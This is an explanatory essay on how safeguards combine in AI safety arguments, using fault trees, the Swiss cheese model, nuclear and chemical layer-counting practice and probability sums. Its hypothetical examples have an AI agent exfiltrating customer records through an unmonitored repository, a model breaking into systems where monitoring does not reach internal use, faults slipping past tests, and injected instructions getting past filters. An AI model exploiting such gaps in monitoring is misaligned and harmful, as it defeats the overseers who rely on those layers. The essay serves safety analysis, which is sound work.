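# Weakest-link and defense-in-depth structure in AI safety arguments

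## What the two pictures say and where they come from

A safety argument is a set of reasons for believing that a system will not cause a named harm. AI developers publish such arguments about their own models, outsiders dispute them, and much of the dispute is about how safeguards combine. Some people see a weakest-link structure, in which the failure of any one part is enough to cause the harm, so safety depends on the worst part. Others rely on defense in depth, the idea that several imperfect safeguards are enough because all of them would have to fail at once. Each of these safeguards is called a layer, and it should stop the harm on its own even if the other layers fail. Both ideas are older than the AI debate. Economists and computer-security specialists did most to develop the weakest-link idea, while defense in depth came mainly from nuclear engineers and people who study accidents.

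Most of the arguments are about alignment, the work of getting an AI system to behave as people intend. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) defines an AI as misaligned when its behavior is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Developers address misalignment during training, before release and in use. Alignment training changes the model itself. In a standard version, described in Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), people judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and training then pushes the first model toward outputs that would score well. Before release, developers test the model for bad behavior, often with help from outside "red teams" that try to provoke it. Monitoring after release lets people or other programs catch harmful actions and stop them.

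Suppose a firm lets an AI agent write and run code on its computers, and wants to stop it from sending customer records to an outsider. The agent can reach the outside world through email, web requests and code uploads to a shared repository. The firm's monitor checks the emails and web requests but not the uploads, because nobody thought about the repository.

One observer describes this as a wall with one low point. However carefully the monitor reads the email, the records can leave with the code. Another observer, looking at the same agent, describes a town behind several walls. The developer trained the agent to leave private data alone, testers spent weeks trying to make it misbehave, and the monitor watches what it does now. For the records to get out, the training must have failed, the testers must have missed the failure, and the monitor must miss the transfer.

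### The two arguments, premise by premise

The first observer's argument, written out, goes like this:

1. The harm occurs if any one part of the protection fails.
2. At least one part has a gap.
3. Sooner or later something will find the gap and go through it.
4. So the harm will occur.

And the second observer's:

1. The harm occurs only if every layer fails on the same occasion.
2. Each layer has holes but works most of the time.
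3. Whatever makes one layer fail usually leaves at least one other layer working.
4. So the harm will be much rarer than the failure of any single layer.

Grant the premises of either argument and the conclusion follows, so the quarrel has to be about the premises. The two first premises look like flat contradictions, and for a given harm and a given list of parts they are. But the observers have divided the system differently. The first has walked along one wall, the monitor, and found the place where it stops. The second has counted walls. Put their findings together and the town has three walls on the email side and two on the repository side, which is worse than the second observer thought and better than the first one feared. (How much better depends on the training and the tests, about which the first observer has told us nothing.)

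People rarely state either argument in full. They say something like "nobody has solved this problem, so we are in trouble" or "we have many safeguards, so we are fine". Both versions skip the third premise, which is usually the doubtful one, and make it easy to miss the other side's point. A critic who finds a hole in one layer has not refuted the defense-in-depth argument, because its second premise allows for holes. A developer who responds with a long list of safeguards hasn't answered much either, unless the list shows that more than one of them applies to the route to failure the critic has in mind.

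### Minimum, sum and maximum

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the weakest link its standard illustration in 1983, and Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The people of a low-lying island called Anarchia fear that the sea will rise. Each of them can build a dike, but the whole island floods if water comes over the lowest one, so the height of that dike sets everyone's protection. An owner who builds higher than the neighbors wastes the extra earth.

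Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares this rule with two others, using the defense of a city as its example, though its real concern is computer security. The people who protect a system contribute efforts x₁, x₂ and so on, which a function F combines into one number. The probability that the system holds rises with F, but by less for each added unit. The three rules differ in their choice of F.

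| Rule | Formula | Varian's city | Efforts of 2, 5 and 9 give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link rule | F = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | One wall, as good as its lowest point | 2 |
| Total-effort rule | F = x₁ + … + xₙ | One wall, as strong as the builders' work added up | 16 |
| Best-shot rule | F = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | 9 |

If the builder who put in 5 now puts in 6, the total rises to 17, but the results under the other two rules don't change. Whether an improvement helps therefore depends on the rule, and nobody can tell by inspecting the improvement alone. Hirshleifer and Varian used the rules to study who would contribute and who would free-ride, but the arithmetic is the same when the x's are a single developer's safeguards. Varian adds that many real systems mix the three rules.

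The best-shot rule differs from defense in depth, though both involve several walls. Take a city with one wall of nine meters and another of five. Under the best-shot rule, the low wall adds nothing, because any ladder long enough for the high wall is also long enough for the low one. Defense in depth addresses a different problem, in which the guards on the high wall fall asleep one night and the low wall happens to hold. The second wall is worth building because nobody knows in advance which wall will fail, and because the guards on the two walls don't fall asleep for the same reason. The formula max(x₁, x₂) includes neither fact. Much of the later disagreement about AI is over whether the threat is more like guards falling asleep or attackers bringing longer ladders.

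Brooks also objects that a nervous owner on the island could build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland side. On a square island split evenly between two owners, this means diking the length of three sides of the island instead of two, so each extra meter of height costs 50% more. But whether the nervous owner floods no longer depends on the neighbor's low dike. Brooks takes this as a reason to doubt that Anarchia is a good example of the weakest-link rule. For safety arguments, it suggests that a weakest-link structure is often a choice, and that builders can sometimes avoid it by spending more. The equivalent of an inland dike would be a firm encrypting its customer records and keeping the key where the coding agent can't reach it. The records could still leave through the open repository, but they would be unreadable.

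### Slices, holes and old decisions

The best-known drawing of layered safety is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. According to Larouzee and Le Coze's *Good and bad reasons* (2020), Reason met John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, through his work on everyday slips, and in 1987 the two sketched a model of accidents on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, an idea from nuclear safety, and Reason added the holes.

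Reason first published the model in 1990 and kept redrawing it through the following decade. A 1997 version, for people who run hazardous plants, had only hazards, defenses and losses as its basic elements. The cheese image came last, in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors that shows each defense as a slice and each weakness as a hole. The Australian air-safety investigator Rob Lee had suggested the image in the early 1990s.

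In the 2000 article, some slices are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, some are people, such as surgeons and pilots, and some are procedures. Unlike the holes in real cheese, the holes in these slices keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

Reason distinguishes two origins for the holes. One is active failures, the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, which usually affect the defenses only briefly. His example is Chernobyl, where operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. This fits slightly awkwardly with a model in which holes line up by luck, since the same crew opened the holes in several slices.

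Latent conditions arise much earlier than active failures. Designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers create them, sometimes through sensible decisions, and they can lie dormant for years before combining with an active failure and a local trigger to cause an accident. They can leave a lasting hole in a defense, such as an unreliable alarm, or create conditions that lead people to make mistakes, such as fatigue or understaffing. At the firm with the coding agent, the decision to leave the repository out of the monitoring is a latent condition of the first kind, and a review team with too many alerts to read is one of the second. A reviewer approving a suspicious transfer late on a Friday is the active failure.

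Larouzee and Le Coze describe how Reason, after studying many accident reports, including the one on the space shuttle Challenger, added a separate path to the drawing to show that management decisions can weaken the defenses directly, without a slip by anyone at the controls. Reason therefore advises looking for latent conditions, which people can find and repair before anything goes wrong. Active failures are hard to foresee in detail, so dealing with them one at a time is endless work.

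Reason also hypothesized in 1988 that a more complex system has room for more latent conditions, which means that each new safeguard brings new places for holes. The number of slices is therefore a bad measure of safety, though Reason still expected a complex, well-defended system to do better than a simple one with poor defenses.

Among the Swiss cheese model's many critics is Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents. She objects that the picture assumes the barriers are independent and that chance plays some part in whether the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) makes a related but less critical point, that the model directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That seems about right for hospital errors, since nobody in a hospital is normally trying to steer the wrong drug through every check. When someone is trying to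 get through, the picture is still usable, but the number of slices is no longer a good reason to think the holes are unlikely to line up.

Perneger also asked health professionals who were comfortable with the model what the parts of the drawing meant. They mostly understood the slices and the holes, but only about half read the arrow as a path toward an accident. Most agreed that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier, even though one would expect a picture of layers to suggest it. Larouzee and Le Coze still defend the model as a thinking aid for people from different professions, and Reason never claimed that an experiment could prove or refute it. That seems a fair defense of the drawing, but it doesn't justify citing the drawing as evidence in a safety argument. Someone has to investigate the particular system to find out whether its holes are small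 and whether they open for separate reasons.

### How defense in depth became a rule for reactors

The phrase "defense in depth" was originally military. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces it in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* to the trench systems of the First World War, and from there to the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Hanford's wartime builders spoke of "lines of defense" and installed a backup to the backup shutdown system. By 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission was telling the public, in a report quoted in NRC (2016), that the destruction of a reactor core would endanger people outside the plant only if "two additional lines of defense" also failed. The commission's chairman applied the term to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress. Under the current design requirements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),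 a nuclear plant "shall incorporate defence in depth", with levels that are independent "as far as is practicable".

Defense in depth is a stricter rule in nuclear safety than the phrase suggests. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels, from sound construction, through control of abnormal operation and of accidents, to emergency plans for people who live nearby. An operator may not run the plant with one level missing just because the other four are in place. The agency also admits that independent levels are not always feasible, and gives the example of sudden failure of the pressure vessel that holds the reactor core. Engineers guard against that failure by choosing materials carefully, inspecting regularly and adding extra margins of strength, which is how one treats a weakest link. The nuclear industry therefore has weakest links even though it requires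 defense in depth, and it knows where at least some of them are.

### The two pictures in the AI debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, urges developers to adopt the "security mindset" of people who protect computers from attackers and treat any unexamined assumption as a likely way in. *Security Mindset*, by a professional who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, applies the same attitude to alignment and warns that a system will not have a protection nobody designed into it.

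On the other side, the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), expects safety to come from many overlapping techniques, safety margins and repeated attempts to break the defenses. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), says that no single "magic" insight will make AI safe and that doing so will require defense in depth, which he also calls the Swiss cheese approach. OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core principles and stacks safeguards so that all of them would have to fail for a safety incident to occur.

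Both sides appeal to computer security, so the dispute is not simply between "security people" and "safety engineers". Barak and Millidge appeal to it in arguing for defense in depth, because people who defend computers also rely on layers. Those people know from experience that attackers look for gaps, which supports the weakest-link argument, and that no single defense is perfect, which supports using several.

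Dung and Mai write that alignment researchers once looked mainly for a single, extremely dependable technique, and now more often plan to use several fallible ones. They think the change is right, since they doubt that any one technique can be reliable enough when the harm would be catastrophic. But they add that every technique has failure modes, conditions in which it has a real chance of not working, and that several techniques with the same failure modes protect no better than one. Their tentative analysis of seven alignment techniques finds a good deal of overlap in failure modes, along with some variety. Whether failure modes differ is the third premise of the defense-in-depth argument, and it has to be checked for any proposed set of techniques.

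Someone judging a safety argument, whether about the coding agent or a far more capable system, can start with its structure. Which combinations of failures would be enough to cause the harm, and would any single failure be enough? If the failures are accidental, how likely is the worst combination? Could a common cause disable several layers at once? Is there an adversarial optimizer, a person or machine that searches for situations in which the safeguards fail, and might the AI itself be one? With a limited budget, is it better to build one strong safeguard or several weaker ones? When several developers share a risk, does the outcome depend on the most careful developer, the least careful, or their combined efforts? Does a developer's published safety argument give evidence on these points, or does it only list safeguards?

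## Drawing the structure of a safety argument

Engineers draw a fault tree to find out which combinations of failures would cause a harm. The diagram starts with the harm and works back to its causes. One practical reason to start with failure, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), is that people agree more easily that an aircraft has crashed than that it is a success. Analysts covered the whole Minuteman missile system with three trees, one for each event they most wanted to avoid.

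Someone reading a safety argument can do a simple version on a sheet of paper, without any probabilities:

1. Name the harm.
2. List the routes by which it could happen.
3. For each route, list the layers that stand on it.
4. Find the cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm.
5. Mark every cut set that contains only one failure.

If any failure is removed from a cut set, the remaining failures are not enough to cause the overall failure. A cut set with only one member is a single point of failure. NASA says these are often "weak links" and focuses upgrades on them.

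### Naming the harm and listing the routes

NASA warns that analysts get the first step wrong surprisingly often, for instance because they never check their definition of the harm with the person who has to make the decision. A fault tree for AI catastrophe shows how much depends on it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, consider an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds humans in all respects. In their tree, six conditions must all hold before a catastrophe occurs:

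- Such a takeoff is possible.
- Someone builds the AI that starts it.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that an AI able to take over the world is not a catastrophe until it uses that power to cause one. Anyone who thinks that losing control is itself the harm has to remove the last three conditions, because they concern what the AI does afterwards. Two people who define the harm differently can therefore count different numbers of safeguards in the same world.

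The list of routes depends on where the analyst draws the edge of the system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US nuclear regulator's original manual, uses the example of a telephone. If the bell is too quiet, the analyst can examine only the telephone, but static on the line may come from far outside the house. The handbook adds that the boundary can change as a system moves from one phase of operation to another. This matters for AI because a developer's staff may use a model for months before any customer does, with different tools and for different work.

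A fault tree includes only the faults that the analyst considers realistic, and it doesn't show which routes to failure are missing because nobody thought of them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, think this is a particular difficulty for AI. The classical methods assume that people can mostly list the ways a system fails in advance, but language models work in open-ended settings, reach decisions by opaque means and can fail in ways that hide the error. One response they describe is to go systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, tracing forward from the system and backward from the harm. That should catch more routes, but nobody can show that it catches all of them. Finding a single point of failure in a correctly drawn tree is therefore stronger evidence than finding none,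 because the tree may leave out a route that takes only one failure.

The third step requires deciding what counts as a layer. The chemical industry has a strict test. The glossary of *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), requires that a barrier that prevents accidents be able to stop the whole sequence on its own. *Independent protection layer*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), adds that neither the event that started the sequence nor the action of another layer may impair it. A monitor that runs on a computer the AI has broken into fails that test, even if it works well against other kinds of misbehavior. A layer's coverage is the set of routes on which it is actually in place.

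### AND, OR and the word "all"

In a fault tree, junctions called gates connect causes to the event above them. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur to produce the event, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. In a safety argument, an AND gate joins the layers on a single route, because the harm gets through only if they all fail. An OR gate joins the routes, because the harm can occur through any one of them. An analyst finds the cut sets by listing the combinations of failures that would open each route, then crossing out any combination that contains a smaller one on the list.

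AND and OR gates swap when a tree describes safety instead of harm. If a system is safe only when A, B and C all work, then any one failure is enough to make it unsafe. If any one of them is enough to keep the system safe, then harm requires all three to fail. Engineers use this rule to turn a fault tree into a success tree, which shows what they would have to guarantee to prevent the harm.

The word "all" can describe either structure, because a weakest-link structure needs all its parts to work and defense in depth fails only when all its layers fail. If a developer writes that its safety case "rests on all five safeguards", the sentence could mean either. Asking what happens when exactly one of the five fails will show which structure the developer means.

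Sometimes the same equipment has both structures. NASA gives the example of a system with two valves side by side, which has to run twice. Each time, at least one valve must open, and afterwards both must close. The valves are two layers of protection against the flow not starting, because both would have to stick shut. But either valve can keep the flow from stopping by sticking open. NASA assumes that each valve has a one in 10,000 chance of not opening and a two in 10,000 chance of not closing, each time. The system then fails about eight times in 10,000, almost always because a valve stays open. A single valve would fail about six times in 10,000, so adding the second makes the system less reliable overall. Similarly, if an AI system has two content filters that can each block a request, a dangerous request gets through only if both miss it, but a harmless request is refused if either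 filter blocks it by mistake.

Some cases fall in between. If a cooling system has three pumps and needs two, it keeps working if one pump fails but stops if any two fail. Its cut sets are the three possible pairs of pumps.

### A developer with three layers

Suppose a developer worries that its new model will break into a computer system without authorization. Alignment training should make the model unwilling to do so. If the training fails, testing before release should reveal the problem in time for the developer to hold the model back. Monitoring during use should catch and stop an attempted break-in. The developer writes that it has three layers of defense and that all three would have to fail for a break-in to succeed.

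There are two routes to this harm. The model could break in while customers are using it, or while the developer's own staff are using it to write code and run experiments during development. The training shaped the model itself, so it covers both routes. The tests take place in the last weeks before release, long after the staff began using the model, and the monitor is connected only to the public service.

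| Route | Alignment training | Testing before release | Monitoring in use | Failures needed for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it | All three |
| Use inside the company during development | Covers it | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Training alone |

Write T for a failure of training, P for a failure of pre-release testing and M for a failure of monitoring. The harm occurs if

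(T AND P AND M) OR T

and this reduces to T, because the bracket can't be true unless T is. For the harm as a whole, the combination of three failures drops off the list of cut sets, since it contains a smaller combination that is already enough. The developer has a stack of three layers and a single point of failure.

This treats a failure of training as one fact about the model, the same inside the company and outside. Perhaps the training fails only in certain situations, so that the model misbehaves with customers but not with staff, or the reverse. The tree then needs two separate events in place of T, and it has two cut sets, one with three failures and one with a single failure. The weak point is on the internal route either way. (If staff also use versions of the model that haven't yet had alignment training, that route has no layers at all.)

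The developer's claim is true only of its customers. The developer would gain more here by applying its existing safeguards to internal use than by adding a fourth layer to the public service, which would make the claim sound better but leave the internal route unchanged. Connecting the existing monitor to internal use, or running the tests before staff get access, would raise the number of failures needed on that route from one to two, and doing both would raise it to three.

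The example is simplified, but the worry behind it is plausible. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the use of AI systems inside the companies that build them, suggests that companies could run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than public ones, though it admits that outsiders can only speculate. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists wider permissions and reduced safeguards as common features of internal use. A model may therefore have the most access on the route with the fewest layers.

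### The wrong formula for a stack

People who know the difference between the two structures can still write down one when they mean the other. Millidge's 2023 essay in favor of stacking many imperfect alignment methods supports the idea with a formula:

p(doom) = (1 − p(failure))^N

Here N is the number of methods and p(doom) is the probability of catastrophe. Since 1 − p(failure) is the chance that a single method works, the right-hand side, read literally, is the chance that none of the N methods fails. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, independently, that chance is about 0.35. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, which is the figure Dung and Mai give for ten such techniques.

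Millidge's verbal argument is clearly the second one, because it requires a misaligned AI to break every method. The formula should have been p(failure)^N. The error is easy to miss because both expressions shrink toward zero as N grows, as the essay predicts. It becomes obvious when the methods improve. If each method fails only one time in a hundred, the chance of doom under the printed formula rises from 0.35 to about 0.90.

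The printed formula correctly gives the chance of safety in a weakest-link structure, where all ten methods have to work. The essay's reasoning still holds once the formula is corrected, but its figures depend on the methods failing independently, which Millidge admits is optimistic.

### Necessary subproblems and alternative safeguards

A list of "what AI safety needs" can hide the same ambiguity. Its items may be necessary subproblems, all of which somebody has to solve, or alternative safeguards, any one of which would be enough. If ten necessary subproblems are unsolved, any one of them can cause failure, whereas ten unsolved safeguards matter much less if an eleventh works.

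*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) lists problems that must all be solved to avoid ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. People must find a way to deploy AGI that prevents global destruction, solve the technical problem of alignment, and have organizations that function well enough internally to manage the deployment safely. "Disjunctive" means that any one of these failures leads to ruin, so an OR gate joins them. Barrett and Baum's tree has an AND gate in the corresponding place, so the absence of any one of its six conditions prevents catastrophe.

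These trees are easier to reconcile than they look. One of Barrett and Baum's conditions is that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, and much of Soares's list fits under it, because the list describes how many things people must get right for those attempts to succeed. The remaining dispute is whether the other five conditions offer any protection. A reader can cross out all five if they are sure that a takeoff is possible, that somebody will start one, that no containment will hold, that the AI won't correct its own goals and that nothing will deter it. The AND gate then has only one uncertain condition left, and the human attempt to make the goals safe becomes a weakest link. But a reader who gives containment a fair chance still has two layers of defense. Counting subproblems won't resolve this dispute, because it is about containment and deterrence.

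Soares grants that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor organization or weak global coordination. That would make these three items on Soares's list partly alternatives to each other, so the list isn't purely one of necessities.

Real safety programs combine the two kinds of structure, because each layer is made of necessary parts. CCPS requires an active barrier, one that works by responding to an event, to detect, decide and act. The developer's monitor has to detect the break-in, recognize it as harmful and stop it in time, and it fails if any of these three parts fails. Each layer therefore has its own OR gate, below the AND gate that joins the layers.

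On the public route, the harm now requires the training, the tests and any one of the monitor's three parts (detection, decision or action) to fail, so there are three combinations of three failures instead of one. If testing also has two necessary parts, finding the bad behavior and persuading managers to act on it, there are six combinations. The harm can happen in more ways than the simple diagram showed, but each still takes three failures. On the internal route, where training is the only layer, any necessary part of the training is a single point of failure.

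The routes have necessary parts too. To break into a system, the model might have to find a flaw, write code that exploits it and reach the target over a network. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes bottleneck analysis, which looks for the step where an intervention would most disrupt such a chain. Cutting off network access could be a layer of defense on this route even though it doesn't change the model's willingness to attack.

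### Errors in counting layers

The chemical industry has more practice than AI developers at counting layers of protection, but it still makes mistakes. After an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, operators of similar sites sent the British safety regulator studies of how they kept tanks from overflowing. Each study listed the events that could start an overflow and the layers that should stop it. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these studies. None explained the method used to identify all the relevant starting events, so readers could not tell whether the list was complete.

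One operator argued that a leak was less likely to catch fire because the site kept ignition sources away from its tanks and valves. Chambers and colleagues point out that these ignition-free zones usually extend only several meters, so they would do little against a Buncefield-type explosion. The operator counted a layer on a route it doesn't cover, which is the same mistake as counting the developer's monitor during internal use. The way to avoid this is to check where each layer's protection ends and fill in a table like the one above instead of a single list.

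In many of the studies, layers listed under separate headings seemed to use the same level sensor or the same controller. The operator with the ignition zones had also listed failure of the tank gauge as a possible cause of an overflow, then counted the gauge's own alarm as a layer that would stop it, even though the alarm fails when the gauge does. An AI developer would make the same mistake by listing "automated red-teaming" and "live monitoring" as two layers when both rely on one classifier to recognize harmful behavior. If the classifier misses a certain kind of attack, both layers fail against it. On the public route, the number of failures needed would drop from three to two, one in the classifier and one in the training.

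The operator also multiplied its risk estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together made the site look ten times safer. Chambers and colleagues reject both factors. CCPS has a separate category, degradation controls, for measures that help keep a barrier working but may not qualify as barriers themselves. Staff training fits better there, and so would a developer's safety culture or incident reviews. These measures can make a layer fail less often, but they don't add a layer to the tree.

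Many of the studies counted an alarm as a layer without stating whether its reliability figure included the valves and pumps needed to stop the flow. Where the fuel came from a ship, they left out the ship's pumps and the radios staff would use to ask the crew to turn them off. An alarm is only the detecting part of a layer, which also needs a working response. The same applies to an AI monitor that flags a break-in at 2 a.m. for a reviewer who arrives at 9 a.m. If the break-in takes ten minutes, the monitor shouldn't be counted as a layer on that route, because it records the break-in but nobody responds in time to stop it.

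## Calculating the risk when failures are accidents

A cut set shows which failures are enough to cause a harm, but not how likely they are. That takes probabilities, and the way to combine them depends on how the failures come about. The simplest case is the accidental one, in which ordinary use decides what situations the safeguards meet. (The sums come out much worse when somebody can choose the situation.)

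When a safeguard fails by accident, the uncertainty is about which input comes next. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault. Likewise, a content filter that can't read a certain language misses every dangerous request in that language, so its failure rate depends on how many users write in that language. A failure rate therefore describes a safeguard in a particular setting, and the rate a developer measured on its own test questions may be wrong for its customers.

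### Chains

Suppose a layer has ten necessary parts, each of which works 99% of the time, and that they fail independently, so one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that all ten work is 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The layer therefore fails nearly 10% of the time, even though each part fails only 1% of the time. For the whole layer to work 99% of the time, each part would have to work 99.9% of the time.

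So this chain is much more likely to fail than its weakest link. The weakest-link rule holds on Anarchia because one sea rises against all the dikes at once, so if the water stays below the lowest dike, it stays below the rest too. But ten parts that fail at random each add a separate chance of failure.

The layer would fail 1% of the time if its ten parts only ever failed together, and 10% of the time if no two of them ever failed on the same occasion. If the parts fail independently, the layer fails 9.6% of the time, which is close to the worst case. A chain therefore fails less often when its parts' failures coincide, because several failures then spoil only one occasion.

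Correlation affects arguments that list the problems people must solve to survive advanced AI. If there are three such problems and each has a 50% chance of being solved, multiplying gives a 12.5% chance of solving them all. But a world competent enough to solve one is probably more likely to solve the others, and in the extreme case, where solving one means solving all three, the chance is 50%. Treating the problems as independent is then too pessimistic. For layers of defense, the same assumption is too optimistic if the layers tend to fail together, since extra layers help only when their failures don't coincide.

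### Stacks

If three layers each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or one time in a thousand. The exact formula needs no assumption of independence:

p(all three fail) = p(1) × p(2 given 1) × p(3 given 1 and 2)

Here p(2 given 1) is the chance that the second layer fails when the first has already failed. The formula is the chain rule of probability applied to a stack of layers. When the layers are independent, earlier failures don't change the chance that later layers fail, so the formula reduces to the product of the layers' individual failure probabilities.

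Suppose the developer whose model might break into a computer system during public use relies on alignment training with a 10% chance of failing, and on testers and a monitor that each miss 10% of the bad behavior in a standard trial. The simple product of these rates is 0.1%. But a model that came through training with a hidden fault may misbehave only in unusual circumstances, which the testers are also unlikely to try. Perhaps they miss 40% of such models, and the monitor misses half the break-ins by models that got past them. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%, which is twenty times the simple product. The testers' 10% was an accurate measurement, but of a different set of models.

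Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), use the chain rule for risks to the whole species. They write the chance that a given risk causes extinction as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents recovery. The second and third numbers are conditional on the stage before. A large asteroid shows why this matters. People might deflect it, and they might survive the aftermath on stored food, but if it causes a catastrophe at all, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global. The middle number is close to 1, so the response layer does almost nothing against this risk, however well it works against a slowly spreading epidemic.

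A layer also has a factor of 1 when it doesn't cover an attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for an insurer's AI assistant. When a user types an instruction meant to override the assistant's rules, the model lets 40% of attempts through, an input filter lets through 30% of those, and an output filter lets through half of what remains, so 6% get past all three layers. When the instruction is hidden in a document that the assistant fetches, the input filter doesn't check the document, and 42% get through. When a request makes the assistant fetch a file the user has no right to see, none of the three layers blocks it, and 100% get through until the insurer adds access controls on the documents, which reduce the figure to 2%.

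### Backing up layers or parts

When layers have necessary parts of their own, the two calculations combine. Suppose there are three complete layers, each with five necessary parts. Each part works 95% of the time, and all failures are independent. One layer then works 0.95^5 of the time, or about 77%, so it fails about 23% of the time. All three layers fail together 0.226^3 of the time, or about 1.2%.

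The same fifteen parts can also be arranged as a single layer with three copies of each of five parts, where any one copy is enough. A given part is lost only if all three copies fail, which happens 0.05^3 of the time, or one time in 8,000. The system fails if any of the five parts is lost, which happens about 0.06% of the time. That is nearly twenty times less often than with three separate layers.

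The cut sets explain the improvement. With three separate layers, the system fails if any one of the five parts fails in each layer, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 fatal combinations. With backup part by part, all three copies of the same part have to fail, which gives only five. *Assembly at system level versus component level* describes the advantage of backing up components as a well-known engineering principle, and it holds whatever the structure of the original system and whatever the probabilities. Whenever one complete layer is working, every part has at least one working copy. But every part can also have a working copy when no layer is complete. For example, the detector might survive only in one layer and the decision step only in another, and separate layers can't combine them.

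Backing up individual parts works only if the copies are interchangeable. A tester's report from last month can't replace a live detector that has just failed, and alignment training doesn't include a detector that could. Across training, testing and monitoring, the developer can therefore only back up whole layers. Within the monitor, the developer could back up individual parts by installing three detectors, each able to alert any of three reviewers, each of whom has three ways to cut the model off. But this adds a new necessary part, the system that routes the alerts. If that system fails one time in a hundred, nearly all the gain is lost.

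The calculation also assumes that three copies can fail separately, which is reasonable for a wire that wears out. But three copies of one program contain the same faults and will all fail on the same input, as Littlewood and colleagues note. A developer who wants backup against one detector's blind spot therefore needs detectors that differ from it.

### The floor under a stack

Sometimes one event disables everything. The layers may run on one computer, for instance, or rely on one classifier. Let q be the chance of such a common cause. When it doesn't occur, let each of n layers fail independently with chance p. The risk is then

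q + (1 − q) × p^n

With q at 1% and p at 10%, it looks like this:

| Number of layers | Risk without a common cause | Risk with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

The second layer reduces the risk a lot and the third reduces it somewhat. After that, the common cause accounts for nearly all the risk, and no number of extra layers can bring the total below q. Adding a fourth layer would lower the risk from 1.10% to 1.01%, while keeping three layers and halving q would lower it to 0.6%.

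The chain rule gives the same totals and shows how the chance of failure rises from layer to layer. After the first layer has failed, the second fails 18% of the time. After two failures, the third fails 55% of the time, and after three, the fourth fails 92% of the time. Each failure is further evidence that the common cause is present, so the later layers are least reliable when they are needed most. A developer who tests the fourth layer by itself will see it fail about 11% of the time and may never notice that it fails far more often after the other layers have failed.

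Errors in the safety analysis belong in q too. In September 2008, during tests at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, an electrical fault damaged part of the machine and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow of helium was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis, according to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026). If several protections take their design limits from the same analysis, one underestimate in it makes all of them too small. This is a good reason to distrust a claim that ten layers reduce a risk to one in ten billion, because the chance that the analysts have misunderstood the system is surely larger than that.

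### Situations that are hard for every layer

A common cause can disable every layer outright, but more often it weakens every layer without disabling any of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of regional wars, which may never threaten extinction themselves but make it harder for countries to cooperate against threats that do.

The mathematics for this comes from software. In the 1980s, engineers who needed very reliable programs, such as those for flight control, considered having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among their outputs. They hoped the programs would then fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that they wouldn't necessarily do so, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

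They start from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. For each input, they consider the share of all possible programmers whose program would get it wrong. Two versions written by separate teams fail independently on any one input, so if 40% of programmers would get it wrong, both versions fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4. But nobody knows which input will come next, and a failure by the first version suggests that the input is hard.

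They illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%, and chance decides which condition applies to both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails 25% of the time. The true figure is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 26%. In general,

p(both fail) = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate

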